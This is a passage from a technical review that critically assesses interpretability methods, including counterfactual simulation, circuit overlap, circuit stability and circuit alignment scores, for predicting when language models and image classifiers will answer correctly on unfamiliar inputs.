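Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor for 8 of the 10 alterations. The paper reports an improvement of 13.84% in average AUC-ROC over earlier methods, which matches the gap of about 14 points between counterfactual simulation's 0.862 and the 0.723 for confidence over the first tokens. On the lira questions, counterfactual simulation ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for confidence. For two of the eight alterations where it did best, typing errors and reworded Harry Potter questions, its lead over the best older method was smaller than the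 standard deviation of its own score, so the older method could easily have scored higher.

Counterfactual simulation lost most clearly on the longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.860 against 0.931 for confidence in the answer tokens. But it would have been hard to know in advance to use that confidence score. On familiar passages, confidence over the first tokens did slightly better than confidence in the answer tokens (0.682 against 0.664), and anyone who had chosen it for that reason would have done much worse on the longer passages.

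The choice of temperature causes a similar problem. It can affect the AUC-ROC because the model picks each token from a large vocabulary, so scaling can change which reply has the higher score. On dollar questions, a temperature of 2 gave 0.804, slightly better than the 0.793 from a temperature of 1. On lira questions, a temperature of 2 gave 0.498, no better than guessing. Using the confidence score and temperature that did best on each task's familiar questions gives an average of about 0.70 on altered questions. Choosing the best combination for each alteration with hindsight raises the average to 0.77, which counterfactual simulation still beats comfortably.

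Its average also fell less when the questions were altered, dropping only 4 points from 0.904 on familiar questions. The average for probes at the last position fell 17 points from 0.883. A developer who compared the two only on familiar questions would have had little reason to prefer the more demanding method.

### The place and the method

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both where it is applied and what it does there. Huang and colleagues tried the same kind of probe in several places, so we can partly separate these two differences. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last position of the prompt, so probes at the last position and at the causal variable give almost identical scores. On the six alterations of the other three tasks, probes averaged 0.70 at the last position and 0.81 at the causal variables, so probing at the causal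 variables helps a good deal even without an intervention.

The researchers also trained probes at many layers and positions for the names task. Probes in many places could predict whether the answer was right when the names were familiar, but only a few still could with Chinese names. Those few were in the places where interchange interventions changed the answer. Probes elsewhere may rely on some detail that happens to accompany right answers in familiar questions.

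Causal features were not always better, though. On the reworded names questions, a probe on background features scored 0.749 and one on the causal variable scored 0.665. The averages support preferring causal features, but this result conflicts with the claim that only such features are reliable. The observational predictors that Kaufmann and colleagues found in the parentheses models also conflict with it.

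Adding the intervention improved prediction further, with counterfactual simulation averaging 8 points more than probes at the causal variables across all ten alterations. One likely reason is that the probes learned what right and wrong answers look like on familiar questions, and wrong answers may look different when the cause of the errors changes. Counterfactual simulation doesn't depend on learning what wrong answers look like. However, part of its lead comes from having a method for extracting the answer from a reply. The version that uses only the probabilities of the first tokens averaged 0.810, and on lira questions it scored 0.624, slightly below confidence.

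### When only part of the mechanism is known

The advantage nearly disappeared on multiple choice. On familiar questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. With the new option labels, counterfactual simulation scored 0.765, the best confidence measure scored 0.761, and a probe at the same place scored 0.784.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the high-level model describes only what their questions have in common. It includes a variable for the position of the chosen option, which the language model turns into a label such as "B", but it leaves out how the language model decides which option is right. Huang and colleagues' conference poster gives an example question about the degree of a field extension in algebra. The language model correctly chose B, for 4, when the options were labelled with letters, but it chose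 Delta, for 6, when they were labelled with words. If it had settled firmly on the fourth position because it got the algebra wrong, transplanting that position into other questions would make it choose the fourth option there too, and the wrong answer would get a high score.

This suggests that the method should do better when an alteration disturbs the part of the mechanism that researchers know. The extra option, which is meant to persuade the model to choose A, seems likely to do this, and there counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 against 0.770 for confidence. One comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the results on names, where the task depends almost entirely on the position of the right name and the scores for Chinese names were almost perfect.

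A choice in the method complicates those near-perfect scores. The method compares the result of each swap with an expected position, which the paper allows researchers to take from either the model's answer or the new question itself. To take it from the question, they must work out which name is not repeated, and that name is the right answer. A predictor built this way could show that the variable separates right from wrong answers, but it would be unnecessary because researchers could more simply compare the model's answer with the right name.

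Huang and colleagues see partial knowledge as an opportunity, since even the shared format of multiple-choice questions gave a useful predictor. Their point is fair, but the model's confidence predicted correctness about as well and required no search for causal variables.

### Does a better-located variable predict better?

For the names and cities tasks, the researchers ran DAS at different places in the model and with different numbers of directions, then compared each result's interchange accuracy with its AUC-ROC on familiar questions. The two tended to rise together, so variables that controlled the answer more reliably when swapped also tended to predict better whether the answer was right. This supports the method's basic idea because it links how well a variable predicts correctness to how well it captures the mechanism.

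The relationship broke down as interchange accuracy approached 1. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. The name of the city in the cities task would be such a feature. Swapping one city's name for another at an early layer should change the answer to the second city's country almost every time. If the model is wrong about the second city, the swap will reproduce the mistake, and the wrong answer will again get a high score.

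High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good predictor, and the poster's statement that it "reliably predicts model output correctness" is too strong. The paper concludes more cautiously that if two candidate locations have similar interchange accuracy, researchers who want to predict behaviour should prefer the one with the higher AUC-ROC. Comparing AUC-ROC requires a labelled set that contains wrong answers, and the ranking of locations on familiar questions may not hold on altered ones.

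### Mild and severe alterations

Another experiment varied the strength of one alteration to the cities task. The prompt in this task contains two example records before the city in question, and the researchers drew both examples from one country and asked about a city in another. The table compares counterfactual simulation with confidence over the first tokens at a temperature of 2, the best confidence score in this experiment.

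| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With the four mildest alterations, the two methods were within 2 points of each other. As accuracy fell further, confidence became a much worse guide, while counterfactual simulation hardly changed. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the seven versions differ in only one respect and the gap widens as the model does worse. (The main results list Suriname with an accuracy of 78%, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.)

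The examples may be leading the model to repeat their country. The activations for a city in Peru might still contain "Peru" while the model writes "Suriname" with high confidence. Swapping the country variable into other questions would then produce "Peru", which contradicts the reply. Huang and colleagues didn't sort the errors this way, but doing so would show whether counterfactual simulation mainly catches replies that contradict the model's internal computation.

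The main comparison uses Suriname, the most severe of the seven, and the researchers picked all ten alterations partly for their effect on accuracy. If the pattern for cities holds elsewhere, the average 14-point advantage applies to fairly severe alterations, and developers might gain very little from the extra work on milder ones.

### Simpler methods that might do as well

All ten alterations keep the task the same. Huang and colleagues define out-of-distribution relative to the mechanism, so the original mechanism should still be able to solve an altered question. A different task would be to say whether an item costs less than $5 or more than $10. The model could use the same two checks, but it should now answer yes when one of them fails. The old high-level model would predict the wrong answers, so researchers would need a new one. We can't tell from the results how the method would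 behave on questions like this.

A much simpler check is also possible when the task stays the same. Anyone who knows that the currency sign doesn't matter can replace the lira signs with dollar signs, ask again and distrust the lira answer if the two answers differ. The model gets 96% of dollar questions right. If its errors on the two versions are independent, this check would catch 96% of the wrong lira answers and flag 4% of the right ones, for an AUC-ROC of 0.96. If instead the model gets a question wrong in lira whenever it gets it wrong in dollars, the check would catch only five in nine of the wrong lira answers and flag none of the right ones, for an AUC-ROC of 0.78. Counterfactual simulation's AUC-ROC of 0.856 is between these two figures.

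The check requires one more answer from the model and no access to its activations, but somebody has to notice what has changed and know how to undo it. Counterfactual simulation treats lira signs, typing errors and reworded questions the same way, without anyone having to identify the change, which could be an advantage when users' questions vary in many ways at once.

The comparison also left out repeated sampling, which avoids the trouble that confidence scores have with long replies. In the price task, the model writes a free-form reply, and the researchers found that confidence worked best when computed over the first 98 tokens. Ten sampled replies of that length would need 980 runs of the network, the same number as counterfactual simulation with ten verified questions. The large win over confidence on lira questions is therefore weaker evidence than a win over repeated sampling would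 be.

The researchers also did not combine their predictor with confidence to see whether it adds information. The two probably detect different errors, so a combination might predict better than either alone, especially on the longer Harry Potter passages.

The test sets also leave out some failures. Huang and colleagues removed replies that were ambiguous, contradictory or too long to contain a clear answer, and kept only prompts for which these made up less than 10% of replies. This makes scoring cleaner, but an unfamiliar question may well cause a model to ramble or misunderstand the task, and a shop would want warning of that too.

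### Larger models and unknown mechanisms

The researchers tested other models only on familiar questions from the cities task. For Llama-2-13b-chat, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence score was 0.649. For Llama-3-8B without instruction training, the figures were much closer, at 0.892 and 0.867. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the best confidence score was 0.898. The researchers didn't run counterfactual simulation on this model because it required too much computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the causal method keeps its advantage in large models. The three models differ in generation and training as well as size, so they can't establish the researchers' conclusion that confidence scores don't improve much as models grow.

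Prior knowledge of the task is a harder obstacle. A few lines of code can answer every price question, so the tasks whose mechanisms researchers know best are also those that least need a predictor. A first test can't avoid this problem, because researchers need the right answers to score a predictor. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes a similar problem with the company's own tests of interpretability tools. Anyone who can sample from the model could get the answers in those tests by running it, but the company mostly uses the tools when no such answers exist.

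Huang and colleagues suggest two uses between these extremes. Benchmark builders could use the score to decide which questions and answers to check by hand. In high-stakes writing such as medical records, a model could insert symbolic references to a structured source (for example, a named field for a patient's blood pressure) instead of writing the value itself. Each reference works like a blank in a template, and researchers could describe how the model should fill it even if they don't understand how it writes the rest.

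They also hope to automate the first step. Other researchers have built tools that describe in words what a part of the activations represents. Such a description could be used to propose a simple chain from input to concept to output, which could be tested with interchange interventions and then used for counterfactual simulation. DAS would still miss some concepts in language models, because it finds only variables that lie along straight directions. People who already understood the task at least in part devised all five high-level models in the experiments, so the experiments didn't test whether automatic descriptions can lead to successful forecasts.

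## Circuit overlap and new formats of the same task

Counterfactual simulation requires a description of the task's steps, but De Varda and colleagues' method does not. They find the units a model relies on in a format it handles well, without asking what those units compute, and check whether the model relies on the same units in a format it handles badly.

The test set has 2,000 problems, each adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem is written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian (in Italian, 44 + 22 is "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa"). The 13 models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and each prompt includes one solved example in the same format. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, and every model showed the same order.

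### Scoring every unit at once

Activation patching takes one run of the network for each unit tested, and even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of units. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by assuming that the output changes linearly with each activation (Nanda, *Attribution Patching*). It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slope of the output with respect to every activation. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position.

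De Varda and colleagues pair each problem x with a version x′ in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus. They record the model's own answers to the two versions, ŷ and ŷ′, and measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer when it reads an input z:

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

They rescale this preference to a quantity M that is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the flipped one. The attribution score of unit i is then

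(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) × ∇_i M,

where a_i is the unit's activation and ∇_i M is the slope of M with respect to it on the flipped problem. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on 44 + 22 and 0.5 on 44 − 22, and the slope is 0.04. Its score is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, so copying this activation from the first run into the second should restore about 6% of the preference.

The usual procedure uses the right answers in place of ŷ and ŷ′, so it locates the units that would produce a right answer. This is little help in Italian, where most models nearly always answer wrongly. Using the model's own answers avoids this, but the researchers then have to drop problems on which the model gives the same answer to both versions. A model that answers 66 to both 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 has made at least one mistake, which is clear from the outputs alone.

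The straight-line assumption can also be wrong. If the slope in the example fell steadily from 0.04 to 0.01 as the activation rose, the true effect would be 0.0375. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to such bends in later parts of the network, and their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses that researchers then check more rigorously. However, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it recovered circuits better on average than the slower methods then available.

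### How far the circuits overlap

De Varda and colleagues define each circuit as the 1% of units with the highest average score across all problems in a format. They consider only units in the MLP layers (which process each position separately, between the attention layers), at the last position before the answer. The overlap between two circuits is their Jaccard index, the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one.

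The average overlap between the digit and English circuits was 0.145. In a model with 100,000 such units, each circuit would contain 1,000. The two circuits would contain about 1,747 different units between them and share about 253 of those (253/1,747 ≈ 0.145). That is about a quarter of each circuit, whereas two random sets of 1,000 units would share about 10.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Shared units per 1,000 | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
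|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 253 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 145 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 129 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

In every model, ranking the three languages by overlap gave the same order as in the table. This is weak evidence, because the amount of English, Spanish and Italian in the training data would probably predict that order too.

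The correlations across models are more interesting but very imprecise. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when four belong to the Qwen-3 family and three to the Llama family. Model size might also explain the correlations, if larger models have more overlap and better accuracy. De Varda and colleagues did not test whether overlap predicts better than a model's size or its accuracy on digits, both of which are much easier to obtain.

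### Predicting single problems

To predict whether a model will solve a problem written in words, the researchers add up the problem's attribution scores over the units in the digit circuit and call the total the problem's loading. Problems that the model solved tended to have higher loadings. The correlation was statistically significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. If loadings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC-ROC of roughly 0.73 for a model that gets 36% of problems right.

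The researchers then checked the result with real patching, copying the activations of the whole digit circuit from the original problem into the flipped one. The model was more likely to have solved the problem when this restored more of the preference. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random units from the same layers. The link with correctness therefore doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption.

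To predict correctness in other formats, the digit circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, loadings on a circuit found from correctly solved digit problems correlated with correctness in the three languages at 0.30 to 0.38. For a circuit found from failed digit problems, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.11. Part of this difference may be noise, because the first circuit came from 1,600 problems and the second from 400. When the researchers selected problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from any format predicted correctness in every other, so a predictive circuit does not have to come from digits.

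This result for single problems may explain the other two. A model's English circuit is an average over all its English problems, including those it got wrong. If right answers rely on the digit units and wrong ones don't, a model with more right answers will automatically have an English circuit closer to its digit circuit. The same applies to the order of the languages. The three levels of prediction are therefore not separate confirmations, and most of the evidence comes from the predictions for single problems.

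### Loading against entropy

The regression for Llama-3.1-8B compared loading with two probes trained on 2,000 labelled digit problems and with two confidence measures: the average log probability of the model's answer, and the entropy of its probabilities for the answer's first token. Entropy was the strongest of these four predictors, and the table shows the share of the variance in correctness that the analysis assigned to it and to loading.

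| Predictor | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Answer entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

These shares can overstate how much a predictor adds to the others. The analysis enters the predictors into a regression in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Suppose loading alone explained 15% of the variance, entropy alone 20%, and the two together 25%. Loading would add 15 points if it went in first and 5 if it went in second, so its share would be 10%, even though adding it to entropy would explain only 5 points more.

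Loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages when the regression included the other four predictors, which is the better evidence that it adds something. Its coefficient was 0.127 in English, but only 0.030 in Spanish and 0.031 in Italian. Knowing the circuit seems to help someone who has already seen the outputs, though apparently not by much in Spanish and Italian, where the models fail most.

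Loading did at least as well as both probes in every language, even though the probes had reached an AUC-ROC of over 0.9 on digits. Unlike the probes, loading also needs no labelled answers. However, entropy doesn't need them either, and it requires only a single forward pass and no backward pass.

As with the lira questions, it would be simpler to rewrite the problem in the familiar format and ask again. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 97% of problems written in digits right, so this would expose nearly every mistake. The researchers suggest extending their method to other cases where a model is strong in one format and weak in another, such as code in Python and in OCaml, a less common language. That would be a more useful test, because translating a program is harder than rewriting a sum.

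### Why a missing circuit is the clearer sign

Accuracy on problems written in words was close to zero when loading on the digit circuit was low. It was better when loading was high, but the outcome was still uncertain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that their method can predict failure with more confidence than success.

A likely reason is that the digit circuit handles only part of the task. To solve "quarantaquattro più ventidue", a model has to recognise the numbers, add them and write the result. The answer will almost certainly be wrong if the units that do the adding are inactive, but it can also be wrong when they are active, because the model may have misread a number or the units may add incorrectly, as they sometimes do with digits.

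But failure is also easier to predict when it is common. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, someone who predicted failure for every problem would be right 93% of the time. The researchers also report that the outcome becomes less certain as loading increases, but this has to happen whenever accuracy rises from near zero towards 50%.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide some evidence that a model can have a circuit for a task but leave it idle. They studied three Llama-3 models on arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of MLP units that mattered in all three formats. They then took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition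 and subtraction. They conclude that the model has one circuit for all formats and sometimes fails to activate it properly. However, their probes could read the answer from the activations at the same position and depth. The copied activations may therefore have already contained the answer, in which case the corrections do little to explain why the model failed to reach it by itself.

### What shared units have in common

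De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why their method works. Their circuits are lists of units, and the model could use the same units for different computations in two formats. The overlap might also have a trivial explanation, such as similar inputs or units that the model needs for every task.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in English number words in five models. The circuit was different when a model had to spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 instead of calculating it. Similar inputs are therefore probably not the reason that the circuits for the two arithmetic formats overlap.

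General-purpose units are a more serious concern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the circuits of six tasks in five models. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual MLP units, the difference was 29.4 points. De Varda and colleagues use individual units, so their digit circuits are more likely to be specific to arithmetic. They didn't test this directly, because they compared those circuits with a random set of units, not with the circuit for an unrelated task.

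Li and Subramani also give reasons to be careful with the overlap figures. Two attribution methods applied to the same task found circuits of MLP units with an overlap of 0.16, close to the 0.145 between digits and English. The two studies select units differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an overlap figure means little unless you know which method found the circuits. Circuits also varied between examples of the same task. Units that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so an average over 2,000 problems may describe many of them badly.

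Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit still works when the task changes form. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) located circuits for pairs of variants of the same task and tested whether each circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on the other variant. Of 136 pairs, 43 passed in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that passed both ways, 0.55 for those that passed one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways, none of which involved arithmetic. Rai and colleagues tested circuits, not the model's accuracy, so their results don't contradict those of de Varda and colleagues, but they make it harder to infer a shared procedure from shared units.

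### Stability across parts of a task

An earlier study, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), compares circuits within a single format. Sun gives every connection in the network a score, the average change in performance when that connection is ablated, and calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. This avoids having to choose a cut-off such as the top 1%. Sun then divides a task into subtasks, for example by the number of digits, and computes the rank correlation K between the soft circuits of each pair. A model is ε-circuit stable if

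inf_S E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε,

where c_s and c_s′ are the soft circuits for two subtasks drawn at random, with commoner subtasks drawn more often. The symbol inf_S means that the least favourable way of dividing the task counts. If the average correlation is 0.7 when Sun divides additions by length and 0.5 when he divides them by whether they need carrying, the model is stable for any ε below 0.5. (Work on image classifiers compares circuits as graphs instead.)

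The first of three case studies tested Gemma-2-2b on additions in which each number had between one and eight digits, giving 64 subtasks. The model's circuits for these subtasks fell into about five groups. Additions with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second. Sun reasoned that the model had not fully learned that order makes no difference to the answer, and should therefore do better with one order. The model was indeed more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. A curve with three adjustable parameters fitted this decline almost perfectly for two of the groups, but each of these groups had only about eight data points.

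The second study had phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, evaluate logical expressions. Parentheses never change the result of an expression containing only "not" and a truth value, so Sun expected a competent model to use the same circuit with and without them. The circuits differed, and adding parentheses lowered performance by 40%. When the expression includes "and", parentheses can change the result. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, as they should, and performance hardly changed. Sun had to know the rules of logic to tell that the difference between circuits was a bad sign in the first case and a good sign in the second.

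These two studies are weaker evidence about prediction than they may seem. Sun extracted each circuit from the same subtask whose accuracy it was meant to explain, and the scoring relied on the correct answers. Anyone with those problems and answers could have measured the accuracy directly. The circuits suggest why accuracy varies, but Sun didn't test whether they predict it better than a measure such as the model's confidence does.

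In the third study, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b whether statements about sport were plausible, such as one about a footballer scoring a touchdown. Sun split the statements into five random groups and found that when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their circuits varied less between groups and their accuracy rose. But random groups don't differ systematically, so, as Sun acknowledges, the comparison measures how much the circuits vary from sample to sample. It doesn't test whether a model keeps using the same circuit when the type of question changes.

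## Ranking image classifiers by how stable their circuits are

De Varda and colleagues tested only 13 language models to see whether shared circuits go with higher accuracy. Image classifiers take much less compute to train, and Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared 48 of them in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026). They tried to rank the classifiers by their accuracy on a visual style missing from their training data.

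Most of the results concern PACS, which contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each classifier learns from three styles, the in-distribution inputs, and the fourth is the OOD test. Each style is left out in turn. Other results use Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles, and DomainNet, which has 345 kinds in six styles.

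The 48 classifiers combine four network designs, four training methods and three regularisation settings (none, dropout or weight decay). One training method, ERM, minimises only the average error. The other three also push the network to treat the training styles alike. IRM penalises a network if its final step suits one style better than another, CORAL penalises differences between styles in the statistics of the features, and DANN trains the features so that a second network can't identify a picture's style from them.

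### From pictures to a score

The researchers start with networks pretrained on ImageNet, freeze their weights and insert small networks, called adapters, at three points late in each network. They train only the adapters and the final classification layer. Then they extract a circuit for each class in each training style. Each circuit consists of adapter units and, in vision transformers, attention heads.

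To find the circuit for dogs in photographs, they set one unit at a time to zero and measure the average change in the network's output for "dog" on photographs of dogs. If that output falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the unit's importance is 0.06. On PACS they keep the 30 most important units at each of the three points. They then connect two units at neighbouring points if setting the earlier one to zero changes the later one's average activation by more than 0.0001. The resulting graph has about 83 connections. Finding it takes about 6,200 runs of the network per class for ResNet-50, a common design.

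A graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are, then compares the circuits. The researchers mainly use one that counts the small branching patterns (treelets) found in both graphs, scaled so that a graph's similarity to itself is 1. This invented example has two classes and two styles:

| | Dog circuit, cartoons | Guitar circuit, cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog circuit, photographs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
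| Guitar circuit, photographs | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is the average similarity within the same class minus the average similarity between different classes. Here it is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 − (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With c classes, the formula is

CAS = (1/c) Σ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij,

where S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in the other. The score can range from −1 to 1, and the researchers average it over all pairs of training styles.

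A low score can have two causes. In circuit drift, the network uses different units to recognise dogs in cartoons than it does in photographs. In circuit entanglement, the circuits for different classes become alike, so the dog circuit in cartoons might resemble the horse circuit in photographs. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the table of similarities also shows which classes are affected.

### Three conditions for a measure

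Older measures compare activations instead of circuits. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two sets of activations, then measures how similar the order of the distances is in the two sets. If the distances among three pictures are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 in one set and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, the order is the same and the RSA score is 1. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, but it uses the sizes of their similarities instead of the order. SVCCA reduces each set of activations to its main directions, then finds directions in the two sets that correlate strongly.

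Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures can't reliably predict accuracy on new styles. They derive three conditions a measure has to meet, each with a theorem about what goes wrong when it isn't met.

A measure must be sensitive to structure, meaning it can distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits. The proof starts with one circuit and builds a second that uses different units but produces the same features near the output on all familiar inputs. A measure based only on those features gives both circuits the same value, although only one counts as robust.

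However, "robust" here means that the circuits are similar, so the theorem shows only that these measures miss changes in circuits. The rerouted network might be just as accurate on sketches. The paper's argument that a perfectly accurate classifier must have stable circuits allows this kind of rerouting and treats it as harmless, which is inconsistent with counting it as a failure in the theorem. Activations from earlier layers might also reveal the rerouting.

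A measure must also separate similarity within a class from similarity between classes. If we swap the columns in the example, the dog circuit in cartoons resembles the guitar circuit in photographs and vice versa. A plain average of the four similarities doesn't change, but CAS falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The theorem generalises this to any measure that ignores which pairs belong to the same class.

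Finally, a measure must not rise when circuits within a class become less similar or circuits of different classes become more similar. According to the theorem, a measure without this property will sometimes rate a larger disturbance as milder than a smaller one, which nearly restates the condition.

CAS meets the last two conditions because it subtracts one average from the other. A measure based on activations could do the same, using the similarity of activations for each pair of classes. Comparing that measure with CAS would show how much of CAS's success comes from circuits and how much from the subtraction, but the researchers compared CAS only with the standard versions of the older measures.

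### What the ranking theorem proves

The abstract calls CAS "the first provably consistent predictor of distributional robustness" that needs neither pictures nor labels from the new style. The main theorem behind this concerns two classifiers whose average scores, over all possible styles, differ by m. If the difference varies from style to style with variance σ², the probability of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling M styles is at most

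σ²/(Mm²).

If the average difference is 0.1 and its standard deviation across styles is also 0.1, the limit is 1 in 3 with 3 styles and 1 in 30 with 30 styles. PACS has three training styles and DomainNet has five. The theorem also assumes that the styles are independent random draws, but people chose the styles in these collections.

A more serious limitation is that "the wrong order" means an order that differs from the order of the classifiers' long-run scores. Even a useless measure would pass this test, as long as it is bounded and the two classifiers' long-run averages differ. To connect scores to accuracy, the researchers assume that a classifier with higher accuracy over all styles always has a higher average score. This is nearly the claim they want to establish, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

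They offer a proof for classifiers that are perfect in every style. It assumes that for any two styles and any class, some pictures could belong to both styles. That is hard to imagine for photographs and sketches, and the researchers measured almost no overlap between these two in PACS. For imperfect classifiers, they rely on the correlation between CAS and accuracy in the 48 models. This correlation is high, at 0.88, but it would be 1 if the assumption held exactly and the averages were precise. The researchers accept that the assumption holds only approximately, which means the theorem no longer guarantees a correct ranking.

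Their experiment on the number of styles, M, has a similar weakness. They report that ranking errors become rarer as M grows, but they define an error as a disagreement with the ranking from the largest available M, so errors were bound to become rarer as M approached that number.

### Results on three collections

The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on the left-out style, averaged over the styles in each collection.

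| Predictor | Pictures in the new style | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | no | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar styles | no | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | yes, unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average entropy on the new style | yes, unlabelled | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Thresholded confidence | yes, unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
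| CKA | no | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | no | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | no | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

CAS beats accuracy on familiar styles as a predictor by at least 0.14 in every collection, and it uses no pictures in the new style. On PACS, its lead over agreement between models was largest for sketches, the hardest style, where CAS scored 0.83 and agreement scored 0.61. The paper explains that confident mistakes can mislead output-based methods when the style changes a great deal, while the circuits remain informative.

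The 0.79 reported for DomainNet needs correcting, because the six scores behind it average 0.76. Another part of the paper gives the DomainNet correlation as 0.725 before a correction for noise. Even 0.725 is higher than the correlation for accuracy on familiar inputs. The results for CKA, SVCCA and RSA are harder to interpret. One passage describes applying them to numerical summaries of the circuits, while another describes applying them to activations just before the output. All three methods also require matching inputs for the two sets of activations they compare, and photographs have no natural match in a collection of sketches.

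The comparison by Banerjee and colleagues also leaves out the number of parameters, a very simple measure that outperformed more elaborate ones among Ho and colleagues' vision transformers. It does include several elaborate measures, such as the sharpness of the loss (0.14 on PACS).

Two other experiments suggest that CAS responds to changes in style. Averaged over the 48 classifiers, the score was highest between paintings and photographs (0.62) and lowest between photographs and sketches (0.28), which matches how different these styles look. The researchers also used an image generator to turn paintings gradually into photographs, and the score fell steadily for all four designs. Neither experiment tested whether the score predicts accuracy.

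Circuits can also differ by chance, as Li and Subramani found in language models. The researchers therefore extracted circuits several times from different pictures in the same style. On PACS, the average dissimilarity between these circuits was 0.10, compared with 0.50 between circuits from different styles, so most of the difference between styles isn't noise. Subtracting the noise raised the correlation with accuracy by 0.03 on PACS and 0.05 on DomainNet.

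### More than the weights

The paper describes CAS as predicting accuracy from a trained model's weights alone, but computing it also requires labelled pictures in several styles and adapters that have been inserted into the model and trained. The pictures are needed because the method extracts a separate circuit for each class in each style. The circuits consist mostly of adapter units, so a developer with a finished classifier that lacks adapters would have to build and train a modified version, and the score would apply to that version.

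Having several training styles is essential. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, because a style's circuits can then be compared only with themselves and the similarity within each class is always 1. The score therefore measures only how much circuits differ between classes, not what changes between styles. Many developers have data from only one source, such as a single hospital, and for them accuracy on familiar pictures would probably be the better guide.

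Anyone with three labelled styles can also run a direct test by training a classifier on photographs and paintings and testing it on cartoons, then repeating this with each of the other two styles left out. The average accuracy would estimate how well that design and training method work on a new style, using only outputs. This takes three extra training runs per classifier but uses the same labelled pictures as CAS. The paper's comparison doesn't include this test. The "accuracy on familiar styles" in the table comes from new pictures in the same styles, which is a much easier test.

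### Other explanations for the lead

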